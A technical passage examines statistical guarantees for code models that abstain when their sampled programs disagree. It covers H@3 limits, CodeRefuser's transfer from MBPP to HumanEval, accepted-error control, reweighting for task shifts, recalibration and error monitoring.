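Dividing by coverage gives the limit for the tasks that the model attempts.

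| Coverage | Highest average H@3 among attempted tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 70% | 29% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 20% or less | 100% |

If the model attempts 30% of tasks, all three samples could be wrong on 67% of those tasks without breaking the guarantee. At 20% coverage, the model could fail every task it attempts. The observed results, including CodeLlama's at 28% coverage, were much better than this, but the guarantee did not ensure that.

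A strong model may also meet the limit without any filter. Qwen2.5-Coder should have abstained on about 18% of HumanEval tasks. If it attempted every task, always failing those and always solving the rest, its average H@3 would be 0.18, which is within the limit.

The limit is also an average over tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a guarantee for any given task, that with 90% confidence the model either abstains or has an H@3 below 0.2. Learn then Test doesn't provide this. An average of 0.2 could mean that every task has an H@3 of 0.2, or that the model attempts every task and has an H@3 of 1 on a fifth of them and 0 on the rest. As a check, they plotted the risk of individual HumanEval tasks and found that more than 90% were below the limit. This is useful, but abstentions count as zero risk, and for Qwen2.5-Coder about 82% of tasks would have been below the limit with no abstentions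 at all. The 90% in the guarantee is the confidence that calibration produced a valid threshold, not the share of tasks below the limit.

H@3 is also a lenient measure for someone who wants one program. It is 0.2 when about 42% of samples are correct, so a single random sample would be wrong about 58% of the time. If those wrong samples all behaved alike, they would win the vote. The guarantee therefore gives little assurance that the majority program is correct.

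The loose limit of 0.2 makes calibration feasible on a small benchmark. H@3 can take any value from 0 to 1, so the exact binomial formula doesn't apply, but Angelopoulos and colleagues give a p-value for such cases. With 98 calibration tasks and a single candidate threshold, an observed average H@3 of about 0.12 is low enough to certify the limit.

### From MBPP to HumanEval

Zhou and colleagues also calibrated CodeRefuser on MBPP and tested it on HumanEval. These are the results for the cluster-ratio rule with the input filter:

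| Model | Precision, calibrated on HumanEval → on MBPP | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 72.0 → 66.7 | 69.9 → 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 73.3 → 40.6 | 53.9 → 40.0 |
| CodeLlama | 91.7 → 91.5 | 91.7 → 91.2 |
| WizardCoder | 61.4 → 72.1 | 66.1 → 62.4 |

They conclude that there was "no significant decline in performance". This fits CodeLlama, whose precision hardly changed, and arguably DeepSeek-Coder, but not Qwen2.5-Coder, whose precision fell by 33 points. Across the four models, precision fell by an average of 7 points and F1 by 5.

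Zhou and colleagues report no significance test, and Qwen2.5-Coder's drop could be partly noise. When they calibrated on HumanEval, only about 66 tasks remained for testing, and the rule would have abstained on roughly seven of them per run. A precision based on so few abstentions is very uncertain. The experiment therefore seems too small to show that performance holds up for this model, and the limited evidence suggests that it does not.

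The MBPP threshold appears to have been too conservative for HumanEval. Recall stayed at about 40%, while the abstention rate rose from roughly 10% to 17% of tasks. The extra abstentions seem to have been mostly on tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder could solve.

In the same experiment, risk stayed below the limit on most tasks. This risk counts each abstention as zero, so extra abstentions can only lower it, and checking it against the limit can't detect a threshold that withholds too much code.

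Transferring a threshold from MBPP to HumanEval is an easy test of the method, since both benchmarks consist of short Python functions. For DeepSeek-Coder, the share of tasks where abstaining was correct was also about 36% on both. Transferring a threshold from MBPP to BigCodeBench or to contest problems would be a much harder test.

### Limiting accepted error directly

*Towards Functional Correctness of Large Code Models with Selective Generation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, guarantees a limit on accepted error (also called the false discovery rate), so abstaining more often doesn't loosen the limit. Accepted error is also closer to what users want to control.

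The paper's other contribution is to label code using automatically generated unit tests. Handwritten tests take a lot of work to write and are often too weak, so the method generates tests with fuzzing and other tools that observe a program as it runs. A known correct program can supply the expected outputs, so each calibration task needs one trusted solution instead of a large test suite. The paper also uses the generated tests to evaluate the finished system, an approach it calls FuzzEval.

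Labels that are easier to produce would help supply more calibration tasks, whose number is the main obstacle to strict error limits. But the guarantee only covers error as measured by the labels. Accepted programs that are wrong but pass every fuzzed test still add to the true error, however many calibration tasks there are.

A less demanding kind of guarantee can allow lower thresholds. *LEC* (2025) limits the ratio of expected accepted errors to expected accepted answers. In the invented example, the threshold of 0.60 returned 180 programs, six of them wrong. A 5% limit allows nine errors on average, so a method of this type might well accept this threshold, which fixed-sequence testing rejected. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes LEC as less conservative than COIN, which, like the binomial test, holds the error below the limit with high probability.

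A limit on the average error still allows some calibrations to produce thresholds with errors above it. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a safety margin to LEC, because a threshold chosen for its results on calibration data may meet the limit there but not on new tasks. LEC's own experiments used questions about text and images, so its coverage on code is unknown.

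### When new tasks differ

All these guarantees assume that the calibration tasks and future tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the model, prompt, temperature and number of samples stay the same. Under these conditions, the guarantees hold even if the vote is a poor signal, because a poor signal only makes the method return fewer programs or none. If the tasks change, the guarantees may not hold. In the earlier comparison, a threshold of 0.50 met a 5% limit on easy tasks but not on hard ones, and calibrating on more easy tasks would not have revealed this.

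Even without any change, the limit applies to the whole mix of tasks, so a user who mostly asks for one hard kind of program, such as the number theory problems mentioned earlier, may get far more errors. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) is about guarantees for separate groups. The straightforward way to get them is to calibrate each group separately. At a 5% limit, this takes at least 45 returned programs per group even if none has an error, so ten programming languages would need at least 450.

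Weighting the calibration tasks can correct for a change in the mix of tasks. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the example of a system for diagnosing diseases from scans, calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults but used on a population with 5% infants. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to its group's share of the new population divided by that group's share of the calibration set. Similarly, if half of the calibration tasks are in Python and half in Rust, but 95% of users' tasks are in Python, each Python task gets a weight of 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 and each Rust task gets a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1.

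Weighting reduces the effective number of tasks, which is commonly measured as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example, 100 calibration tasks have an effective number of about 55. In the reverse case, with 95 Python tasks and 5 Rust tasks but users who want equal amounts of both, the effective number is only 19 because the result depends so heavily on the five Rust tasks.

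The weighted errors also no longer follow the binomial formula. A simple fix is to discard tasks at random until the mix is right, after which the ordinary test applies. In the first case, that means keeping all 50 Python tasks and about three of the Rust ones.

Weighting assumes that we know how often each kind of task occurs and that a task of a given kind is as likely to end in a wrong program as before. It can't help with a programming language missing from the calibration set. It also doesn't help if the model changes, or if the new Python tasks are easier to misread than the old ones and the weights don't account for that.

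**Recalibration** is the alternative when tasks change gradually. The user keeps collecting labelled tasks and calibrates on the most recent ones, or gives progressively less weight to older tasks. If the weight falls by 1% with each new task, the effective number of calibration tasks levels off at about 199. The same tutorial tests a rolling window on temperature forecasts whose data change abruptly. The forecasts' error rate rose at the change, then quickly returned to its target. But the tutorial gives no formal guarantee for this case, because nobody could measure how different the old and new data were.

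The difficulty for code is getting labels, because someone has to write tests or read the programs. Old labels are of little use after a model update, because both the vote shares and the majority programs may have changed. The old tasks and their tests can be reused, but the new model has to attempt the tasks again.

Monitoring can show that a threshold has stopped working, but it doesn't fix the threshold, and a small check often misses a moderate rise in error. Suppose someone checks 40 randomly chosen returned programs and raises an alarm if five or more are wrong. If 5% of all returned programs are wrong, as intended, the check raises a false alarm about 5% of the time. If the error rate has risen to 20%, the check detects the rise 92% of the time, but if the rate has only doubled to 10%, it does so just 37% of the time.

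A system can also check for unfamiliar tasks before it votes. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated an image classifier to abstain on images unlike its training data, while rejecting at most 5% of familiar ones. It flagged more than 99% of images from a different collection. Unfamiliar programming tasks would probably be harder to detect this way. For example, the HumanEval task about overlapping intervals looks like any other short exercise, but the samples still agreed on a wrong program.
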